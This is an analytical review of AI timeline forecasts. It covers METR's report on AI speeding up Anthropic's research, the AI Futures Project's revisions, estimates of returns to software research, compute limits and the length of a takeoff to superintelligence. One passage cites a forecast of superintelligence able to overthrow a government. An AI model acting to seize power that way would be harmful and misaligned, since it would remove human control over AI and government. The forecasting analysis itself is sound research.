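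The weak point is that this is inferred from Anthropic's incentives, not from data on what it did. The calculation assumes that extra compute costs the same no matter how much Anthropic already uses. In practice, Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and its customers. Barlark reports Tadepalli's estimate that AI would get the full 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. He finds it hard to believe that a leading company would have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, since deciding how to use compute is one of its main concerns.

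A steep rise in cost isn't absurd, though, because Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and moving chips to research would have lost it a lot of business. METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next 12 months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can assign more, but it could also mean that researchers already had enough. METR saw internal figures that might show which reading is right, but Anthropic redacted them, so outsiders can't check.

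"Due to AI" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic moved compute into experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. Somebody deciding how to slow AI research would still want to separate AI's direct effect from the effect of moving compute, since limits on experiment compute would be more effective if Tadepalli's version is right. A forecaster needs to separate them because AI's contribution can keep growing as models improve, but a company can move existing compute into experiments only until there is none left to move. For example, if experiments used a quarter of Anthropic's compute before the acceleration, reallocation could increase experiment compute fourfold at most.

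Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Six months earlier, its best public model was far behind theirs, and its own results on automating research still look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If better internal AI were now the main driver of progress, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models. Google also has a lot of compute, which could make up for less helpful AI, at least for a while.

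Kwa's note gives a reason for concern even if much of the speedup comes from compute. Suppose that over two years Anthropic's compute grew eightfold and its labour uplift reached 3.5x. AI alone would have doubled the pace of its research, but AI and compute together would have made research effort about five times as large. Some of that effort would go to keeping up with harder problems, as it always has, but models would still improve faster than a forecaster would expect from AI's contribution alone.

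## Why do the near-term forecasts keep moving?

The AI Futures Project took five days to produce a new forecast from METR's report on Anthropic. This was the latest of several large revisions since the group published *AI 2027*, some of which moved the forecast earlier and others later.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo: most likely year 2027, median 2028. Some colleagues: median in the early 2030s |
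| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) | Kokotajlo: median late 2029. Lifland: median 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: median mid-2028. Lifland: median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: median November 2027. Halstead: January 2029. Lifland: January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
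| November 2026 | SAR | All the forecasters: probably during 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35-65% chance before 2028 |

The rows use different milestones, which makes November's move look smaller than it was. A SAR must also qualify as an AC, so a forecast of a SAR in 2027 implies an AC by then. Lifland's median for AC therefore moved at least two years earlier in under three months. Over the previous 16 months, Lifland's date for automated coding had gone from 2030 to 2032 and back to the start of 2030.

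### What "2027" meant

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the *AI 2027* scenario close to their most likely year rather than at their medians, which were later. Press reports often treated 2027 as the date the group expected, so in November 2025 the group added a note to the scenario's opening page to correct the misunderstanding.

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario was meant to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true but would have given readers fewer specific claims to test. Astral Codex Ten suggested thinking of AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance that events would move at least that quickly.

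The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, in order, which may also have made it fast. Suppose a story has three stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the likelier length for each stage will describe a three-year path, but there is only a 22% chance that all three stages go that quickly. The most likely total is five years, with one slow stage, which has a 43% chance.

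### Different reasons for each revision

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast for full coding automation back by about three to five years, mostly because it had corrected its model.

Kokotajlo and colleagues made April's revision in response to events. Besides the faster time horizons and Claude Opus 4.6, they cited the popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting even earlier dates for automated research. If nobody at the companies had expected AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did was slight evidence for it.

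In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their dates only a little but felt somewhat more confident in them because they had better methods and more evidence. METR's report then showed that the improved model had missed something important.

### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and estimated, for each measure, how fast the world was moving relative to the scenario. In February 2026, the overall estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, with more data, the estimate rose to about 75%. By August, the group put it at roughly 70-90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

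The group converts a pace of progress into dates by dividing the scenario's timings by that pace. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, it would happen from spring 2027 to spring 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned that slower growth in compute and staff would delay these dates, not counting any speedup from automated research.

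The average depends a lot on how the group calculates it. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, or 84% using the median. The group also dropped some older predictions from August's grade, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so some of the rise since February may reflect a change in the grading.

Progress also varies by measure. In a critique, the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's uplift to research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted by then, and that the 65% figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The uplift figure is low partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario. Revenue at the leading companies was 80% of the prediction in February and later exceeded it.

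The group thought the scenario's chapter on early 2026, about coding automation, had held up very well. The next chapter was less accurate. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI.

Then in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons don't use exactly the same quantity, but AI's contribution to research had apparently gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within nine months. Either that contribution grew extremely quickly or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. Both estimates rest heavily on judgement, so both explanations could easily be partly true.

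### How the group reached its November forecast

The group wanted to publish quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It had inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report, an outcome its August model had given a chance of under 4%. It kept only the simulated futures with that speed-up, then compared their dates with several quick extrapolations.

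| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November | Median February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

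The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it assumes that AI will speed up research further as it improves. The research-taste line assumes only that the recent pace will continue. That pace is well above the historical one, so even the straight line reaches a SAR in 2027.

The runs that passed the filter also start from a stronger AI. In the median case, the AI's research taste in September 2026 already matched a median researcher's. That is debatable, because P-Zero Research's early results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts only on tasks with checkable answers, and METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. If something other than good taste produced the speed-up, February is too early.

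The uplift-per-point method extends a pattern in which each extra ECI point has added more uplift than the one before. If the staff's reports of their own uplift are accurate, the method gives December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the method gives July. Assuming AI helped less in the past makes the date earlier because uplift must have risen faster to reach today's level. For the same reason, also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May made the filtered model's date later.

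For the fourth method, the group used Anthropic's chart of how much of its own research work AI had automated to various degrees. Extending the chart gives late 2027, provided the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. They may well be harder, because companies tend to automate the easy work first. But the method also leaves out any further speed-up from automation.

Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep improving its own software ever faster without more chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats whether AI can do this as a separate question. METR's report moved Davidson strongly towards expecting early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

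The latest forecast, mid-2028, relies on the most favorable data, which is Anthropic staff's reports of their own uplift. The staff probably exaggerate, which would make the forecast too early. But the group also thinks growth may be faster than exponential, which would make it too late, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Most of these methods give dates in 2027, but they aren't independent of one another. They rely heavily on Anthropic's own figures and METR's interpretation of them, so a mistake in either would move several dates at once.

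### Other forecasters have moved too

In January, Cotra forecast that METR's time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. That soon looked too low, but the March guess of over 100 hours was probably too high. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from the working week that METR reported in November to only about 50 hours by the end of December. Even allowing for METR's change of tasks, one of the best-informed forecasters in the field seems to have guessed too low and then too high on a question that would be settled within the year.

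Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that AI would improve very fast in 2025, perhaps reaching an 8-hour horizon by August. AI didn't reach that horizon by then, and progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps despite several much larger training runs. In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Greenblatt describes these guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", so they might change by several points on another day, even without new evidence.

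METR's report prompted another round of revisions. Cotra pointed out the next day that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, and he earlier led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. That is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI by the end of 2027, although overthrowing a government is a very different test from doing office work.

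Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows AI down, Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. The disagreement with the AI Futures Project could therefore be small, perhaps 45% against 60%, even though the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of 50%.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are further apart. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked them how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said above 50% and Erdil said around 20%, and they agreed that this wasn't a huge difference.

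Their forecasts for next year have much less in common. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Each described the future he thought most likely, so the descriptions don't show how much probability each gives to the other's forecast.

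### Do forecasters update in only one direction?

Tadepalli finds people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". When METR's report came out, some people posted that it made them feel physically ill. If forecasters respond strongly to evidence for early dates and hardly at all to evidence for later ones, their forecasts will move earlier whichever way the evidence points overall.

A large jump after one report isn't enough to show this bias. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone gives a SAR by the end of 2027 a 30% chance, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a forthcoming report will reveal a dramatic speed-up, which would raise the figure to 75%. In the other 90% of cases, the figure should fall to 25%:

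0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 25% = 30%

A rare jump of 45 points can balance many small retreats of five points each. Jumps without retreats would be worrying, but small retreats are easy to miss because few people publish a post about a month in which little happened.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast much later in December 2025, but this is a weak answer to Tadepalli because most of the change came from fixing its forecasting model. Greenblatt's reaction to 2025 is a better answer because he was responding directly to AI's failure that year to make the jumps that had seemed possible.

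Forecasts can also keep moving earlier because new evidence keeps supporting earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. The forecasts in Todd's own March 2025 article were also too slow, though critics had accused Todd of falling for company hype.

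The leaders of AI companies were the main exception, because they were slightly too optimistic. Things they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon be a harder test, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that it was unlikely to come true.

If the forecasts had been too slow for so long, as Todd's findings suggest, forecasters should have noticed and changed them sooner. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about November, asking why people needed METR staff to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. He also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

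Mowshowitz has the better case on the record up to October, because forecasters' main mistake was to expect too little progress. But Todd published before METR's report, so the findings can't show that the November revisions were the right size. Cotra's March forecast also shows that people correcting an underestimate can overshoot.

### Does Google DeepMind's return count against early dates?

Tadepalli also counts Google DeepMind's return to the frontier with its Gemini 4 models as evidence that help from AI doesn't yet determine which company leads. Both Tadepalli and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written the company off.

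Google doesn't report an acceleration like Anthropic's either. According to FutureSearch (2026), the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. FutureSearch gives about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing such a threshold before the end of 2027. Google therefore seems to have caught up without much of the acceleration that the early forecasts depend on.

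The comparison exaggerates how far Google had to come, though. Tadepalli's reference points from six months earlier were Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Flash is Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, so part of the gap came from which models each company had released. It is also easier to follow than to lead, because followers can see which approaches worked.

More importantly, the speed-up that METR found is too recent to have produced a large lead. Suppose AI's effect on Anthropic's pace rose steadily from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November. The average would be 1.45x, so Anthropic would have gained about 2.7 months of ordinary progress over those six months (0.45 × 6). A competitor with plenty of compute could close that gap with one good model.

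Google's return is therefore only weak evidence against a 1.7x speed-up. The evidence would be much stronger if Google stayed level, because over another year a company with that speed-up would gain more than eight months on a rival that got no help from AI. If Google were still level at the end of 2027, and still reported little acceleration of its own, the early forecasts would be hard to defend.

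### Why small changes move the date so far

The public evidence for the acceleration is a few points on a chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's capability index with different trend lines. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, so dprkay infers that they are versions of the same models. If so, they add less information than two new models would.

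dprkay found that the points fit quite well with a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this combination is harder to rule out. It matters because a forecaster should extend a slope into the future but not a jump that has already happened.

Unreleased models also make forecasts jump suddenly. Outsiders can follow public models month by month, but they learn about internal ones only when a company publishes something or gives an evaluator access. METR's report revealed many months of internal progress in one day, so the forecasts would have jumped even if that progress had been steady.

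Because of Anthropic's redactions, the AI Futures Project then had to estimate AI's effect from a few rounded figures. METR's range for the whole acceleration was 1.3x to 3x. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its own effect could be from 1.24x to 2.6x. Tadepalli argues that experiment compute caused much of the acceleration, which would lower the estimate of AI's direct effect to about 1.4x.

Growth magnifies these differences. The table counts the part of the speed-up above 1x as AI's contribution and assumes it keeps doubling as quickly as it did between May and November. The target, progress at ten times the normal pace, is arbitrary.

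| Speed-up in May | Speed-up in November | Doubling time of AI's contribution | Wait until progress is 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 2.6x | 2 months | 5 months |
| 1.2x | 1.7x | 3.3 months | 12 months |
| 1.2x | 1.4x | 6 months | 27 months |
| 1.2x | 1.24x | 23 months | 10 years |
| 1.05x | 1.7x | 1.6 months | 6 months |
| 1.35x | 1.7x | 6 months | 22 months |

The November figures in the first four rows are all within METR's range, yet the resulting wait ranges from five months to ten years. The last two rows change only the May figure, and nobody measured AI's effect that month precisely enough to distinguish 1.05x from 1.2x.

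Errors that affect both months by the same factor change the forecast much less. If AI's true contribution was half as large in both May and November, the doubling time would stay at 3.3 months and the wait would grow only from 12 months to about 15. Outsiders can't tell which kind of error is present because Anthropic removed the intermediate measurements that would help.

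## How long from automated AI research to superintelligence?

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, superintelligence could follow within months or take another decade. The wait depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches expert researchers and costs the same to run as today's AI, one leading company's existing chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

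When AI software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more automated researchers, who can then improve the software further. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the automated workforce grows faster than the amount of work each improvement takes.

### Returns to software research

Economists summarise this contest in one number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of compute.

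In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If r is 1.2, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, for efficiency to double. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it. It takes 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long, or 11% less. The general rule is:

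time for the next doubling ÷ time for this one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work as the last, so it takes 19% longer.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take 3 ÷ 0.109, or about 27 months. The table shows how long various efficiency gains would take.

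| Total gain in efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 32-fold | 22 months | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 1,000-fold | 6 years | 30 months | 19 months | 10 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 41 years | 5 years | 25 months | 11 months |

Nobody knows how large a gain superintelligence requires, and this matters as much as r. If a 32-fold gain is enough, even a loop that is already slowing down reaches superintelligence in less than two years.

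The initial doubling time of three months is also an assumption. Software efficiency has recently grown about 2.5- to 3-fold a year, which means doubling every eight or nine months. Automation would have to make software progress about three times as fast to reach the table's starting rate.

The calculation also assumes that r stays constant, that every improvement takes effect immediately, and that twice as many AIs get twice as much done. The last assumption is optimistic because researchers often duplicate one another's work. If doubling the workforce raised its output only 1.4-fold, each doubling at r = 1.2 would take 6% less time than the one before instead of 11%, and the limit would rise from 27 months to 53. The threshold would still be r = 1, because estimates of r come from human research, so they already reflect this duplication.

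### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The newest estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), in which efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms, 0.92 ÷ 0.86, gives an r of 1.07.

Earlier estimates come from several fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper on the size of a software explosion used image recognition. Eth and Davidson compared several fields in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill also examined language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI.

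| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53-1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4-3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1-4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73-2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07-3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45-2.52 |

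Most central values of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Small differences in r matter near this threshold. In the example above, an r of 1.07 would put the limit at 68 months, compared with about 11 months for an r of 1.89.

The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill call their measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth that range from 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year. His main one covers 2024 and 2025, while the staff figures start in late 2022. He also counts only staff as research effort. If experiment compute made up 45% of research effort and grew threefold a year, his r would fall from 1.07 to 0.95.

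Greater efficiency may not be enough, because it only makes AI cheaper to run on tasks it can already do. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore adds a second requirement, that the share of research tasks only humans can do must shrink fast enough. He estimates from METR's time horizons and task lengths that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

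In his simulations, 85% of runs met the second requirement, 56% met the requirement that r exceed 1, and 49% met both. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure, since learning how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning everything else in the model.

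In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They put r at about 1, so research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency for the loop to sustain itself. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Those points would have to raise research effort about tenfold, or roughly 15% per point.

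Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Even if AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, their productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. The feedback loop was therefore probably not self-sustaining when Cunningham and colleagues published in September, although they thought it was getting stronger.

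### Could compute stop the loop?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calls limited compute the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone, because experiments need so much of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips, and running the researchers would itself take up some of those chips.

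In Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress, research labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45. If labour doubles and experiment compute stays fixed, research goes only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.78 times as much work as the last, so it takes 22% longer, and a loop that would otherwise accelerate slows down. To keep accelerating, the loop would need an r above 1.8, and among the central estimates only the one for language models is that high.

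The best reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that new algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. With r at 1.2, the loop still accelerates if each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run at least 1.55 times as many useful experiments. Researchers can also predict some large-scale results from very small models, and AI might get better at this.

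Research taste could help even more, and the AI Futures Project expects it to be the main driver of any software explosion. In the fastest takeoffs in its December 2025 model, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last, even without more compute or better coding. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity". Tadepalli's model omits both experiment compute, which is the main constraint on a software explosion, and research taste, which is one of the main ways around that constraint.

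But some improvements work only at large scale. One of the efficiency estimates that Tadepalli uses comes from retraining older types of model with and without particular innovations. The innovations account for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but without larger training runs the gain would have been only about 2.6-fold. If Tadepalli used this estimate alone, r would be about 0.1 and the loop would fade almost immediately. However, researchers might have found different improvements if their compute had been fixed, since they had little reason to look for methods that worked without more of it.

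Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. If r is close to 1, even a moderate shortage of experiment compute would stop the loop. The shortage would matter less if AI developed much better research taste than any human, but historical data can't test that possibility.

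### Waiting for the next model

Training runs also slow the loop, and large ones can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop its generation time. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity by any finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which seems highly unlikely in practice.

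Suppose improvements in the r = 1.2 example take effect only every three months, when a new model replaces the old one. Efficiency then reaches 1,000 times its starting level after about 30 months instead of 19. At 27 months, when the original calculation reached infinity, efficiency is about 780 times its starting level.

Growth is still extremely fast with retraining included. Each generation also improves on the last by a larger factor, from 1.7-fold in the first to 3.2-fold in the tenth. Retraining therefore rules out infinite growth but not a takeoff lasting two or three years.

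Companies could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving one model with extra training instead of training a new one from scratch. They could also use more efficient methods to finish training runs sooner, but then they couldn't use the same efficiency gain to train a better model.

Other steps have to happen in order. If ten experiments each take a week and each depends on the result of the one before, they take ten weeks no matter how many AIs are available. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such delays would slow an explosion.

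### How far can software improve?

Some parts of AI software are already close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses chips at 50% of their capacity, which can improve at most twofold. Other parts have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

Uneven progress can also end a period of rapid growth. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total cost falls to 50.5% of what it was, so training becomes less than twice as efficient. Further work on the first process then saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so they think such "growth spurts" are likely.

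AI researchers who discussed these limits in September disagreed about which would matter most (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that a model's weakest skills limit what it adds to research, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, thinks the main question is how far current AI methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

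Training data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues write that, on current trends, there won't be enough new internet data after 2028 for AI to keep improving even at today's pace. But *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study suggesting that automated researchers could do much of the work of improving data. The study compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, which automated researchers could develop.

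Forecasters can infer little about takeoff from the existence of a limit unless they know where that limit is. Ord notes that an intelligence explosion can pass through a huge range of abilities before it levels off.

### More and better chips

AI could also improve hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from one in which AI designs better chips, which then run more capable AI.

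Ord describes an early version of this idea by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI did all the work of making computers faster, each doubling in computer speed would halve the time needed for the next. The first might take two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the whole infinite series would fit into four years. But making faster chips has required more and more researchers and money. Chan and colleagues expect hardware to respond much more slowly than software, because manufacturing chips and building the factories for them take years.

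Growth in hardware can sustain a feedback loop that would fade on software improvements alone, and the loop amplifies that growth. In the compute-limited example, with r at 1.2, progress slowed because experiment compute was fixed. If the company's total number of chips doubled every year, software efficiency would eventually double about 3.5 times a year, two to three times the recent pace of software progress.

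AI companies can get this benefit before AI-designed factories exist by using their revenue to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. But if the expected slowdown in chip supply comes before research is automated, the loop will have less growth to amplify.

### Published takeoff lengths

Davidson's best guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) was that AGI would lead to superintelligence in less than a year unless people chose to go slower. Davidson's later model with Houlden has three main inputs: how much full automation speeds up research at first, the value of r, and how far software is from its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance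 that they would compress more than ten years into less than one.

According to Lifland and colleagues, Davidson's toy model from November 2026 gives superintelligence in around a year if software alone can sustain the loop. The model starts from the present, when people still do much of the research, so the time between full automation and superintelligence would have to be well under a year. Whether software alone can sustain the loop is quite uncertain, since many estimates of r include values below 1. Sustaining the loop also doesn't guarantee a takeoff this short. In the table above, an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of three months give a 32-fold gain in a year, and superintelligence might need much more.

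Other forecasts measure different stretches of the path.

| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario, as summarised by Astral Codex Ten | AI passes the human level in mid-2027 | Superintelligence in early 2028 | Under a year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) | Superintelligence (ASI) | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% chance of under 3 years |
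| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | AI progress ten times as fast | About 1.5 years if r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows research |
| Patel, November 2026 | An AI like a future GPT-7 or GPT-8 | AI as generally capable as people | Within a year |

Lifland's forecast starts at the earliest point, when AI has taken over coding but people may still lead much of the research. It is also the only one in the table that gives the probability of a slow takeoff, with a 40% chance that takeoff lasts at least three years.

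Using the AI Futures Project's model alone, Lifland estimated a 26% chance that takeoff would take less than one year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. Lifland raised the second figure much more than the first, mainly because the model leaves out automated hardware research and production, which act slowly but could bring superintelligence within three years if the software feedback loop weakens. Lifland also expected companies with abundant AI labour to switch to research that needs less experiment compute.

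Halstead's August caps on takeoff length dealt with the same omission more directly. If a run would have taken 20 years to go from AC to TED-AI, the caps shortened it to ten years or less, unless the run drew no cap. The six-month floor lengthened some of the fastest runs.

The caps and the floor are rough guesses about when hardware starts to help and how quickly a company can put research to use. Kokotajlo, too, trusted the December model's takeoff forecasts less than its timelines, because so few people have studied what happens once AI does the research. METR's report has since given forecasters better evidence about when that stage might begin, but much less about how long it will last.

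## How does automating checkable tasks change the long tail?

Forecasters mostly agree that AI will keep improving at work a computer can score. They disagree about whether this will soon make AI good at judgement, very long projects and fields where feedback is slow or expensive. Doubt that it will is the main reason to put much probability on timelines that run past 2040.

Skill at checkable tasks could spread to other tasks in two ways. It could carry over directly, so that training on code and mathematics also made an AI a better manager or biologist. Or AI could use the skill to automate AI research, and the automated researchers could then work out how to teach AI everything else.

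The evidence that skill at checkable tasks carries over directly to the long tail is weak. In the Redwood Research post from spring, Greenblatt suggests that an AI's taste in a field comes mostly from reinforcement learning in that field or from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pretraining was improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. The case for early superintelligence therefore depends mainly on automated research.

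### Can AI do research without much taste?

Greenblatt had been trying to automate small AI safety projects, and the biggest obstacle was the AI's poor judgement. It made bad choices or treated results as good when they weren't. Greenblatt often got around this by making the AI do each project far more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. It could then complete large parts of straightforward projects, work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks.

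Brute effort of this kind might speed up AI research a lot. As Greenblatt understands it, much current progress comes from fairly routine work, so very fast engineers could accelerate it even with mediocre research taste.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research suits today's AI better than mathematics does. He says mathematicians care more about a new concept, such as group theory, than about settling a long list of conjectures, while AI companies mainly want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody has a theory of why it works. Patel quotes Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that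 ability.

Patel's main example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central component, as a way to pass information across long sequences. An AI that tirelessly combined known ideas might have found the transformer.

This is easier to say in hindsight, because in 2015 the winning combination would have been one of a great many that looked promising. If there were 1,000 of them and each test took a ten-thousandth of a company's yearly experiment compute, the company could try them all in about five weeks. If each test took a hundredth, it would need ten years. Trying many ideas can make up for a lack of research taste when small experiments show which ideas are good, but much less so when only large ones do. Greenblatt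 thought that, at the rate of progress in spring, AI was at least several years from using expensive experiments better than top human experts.

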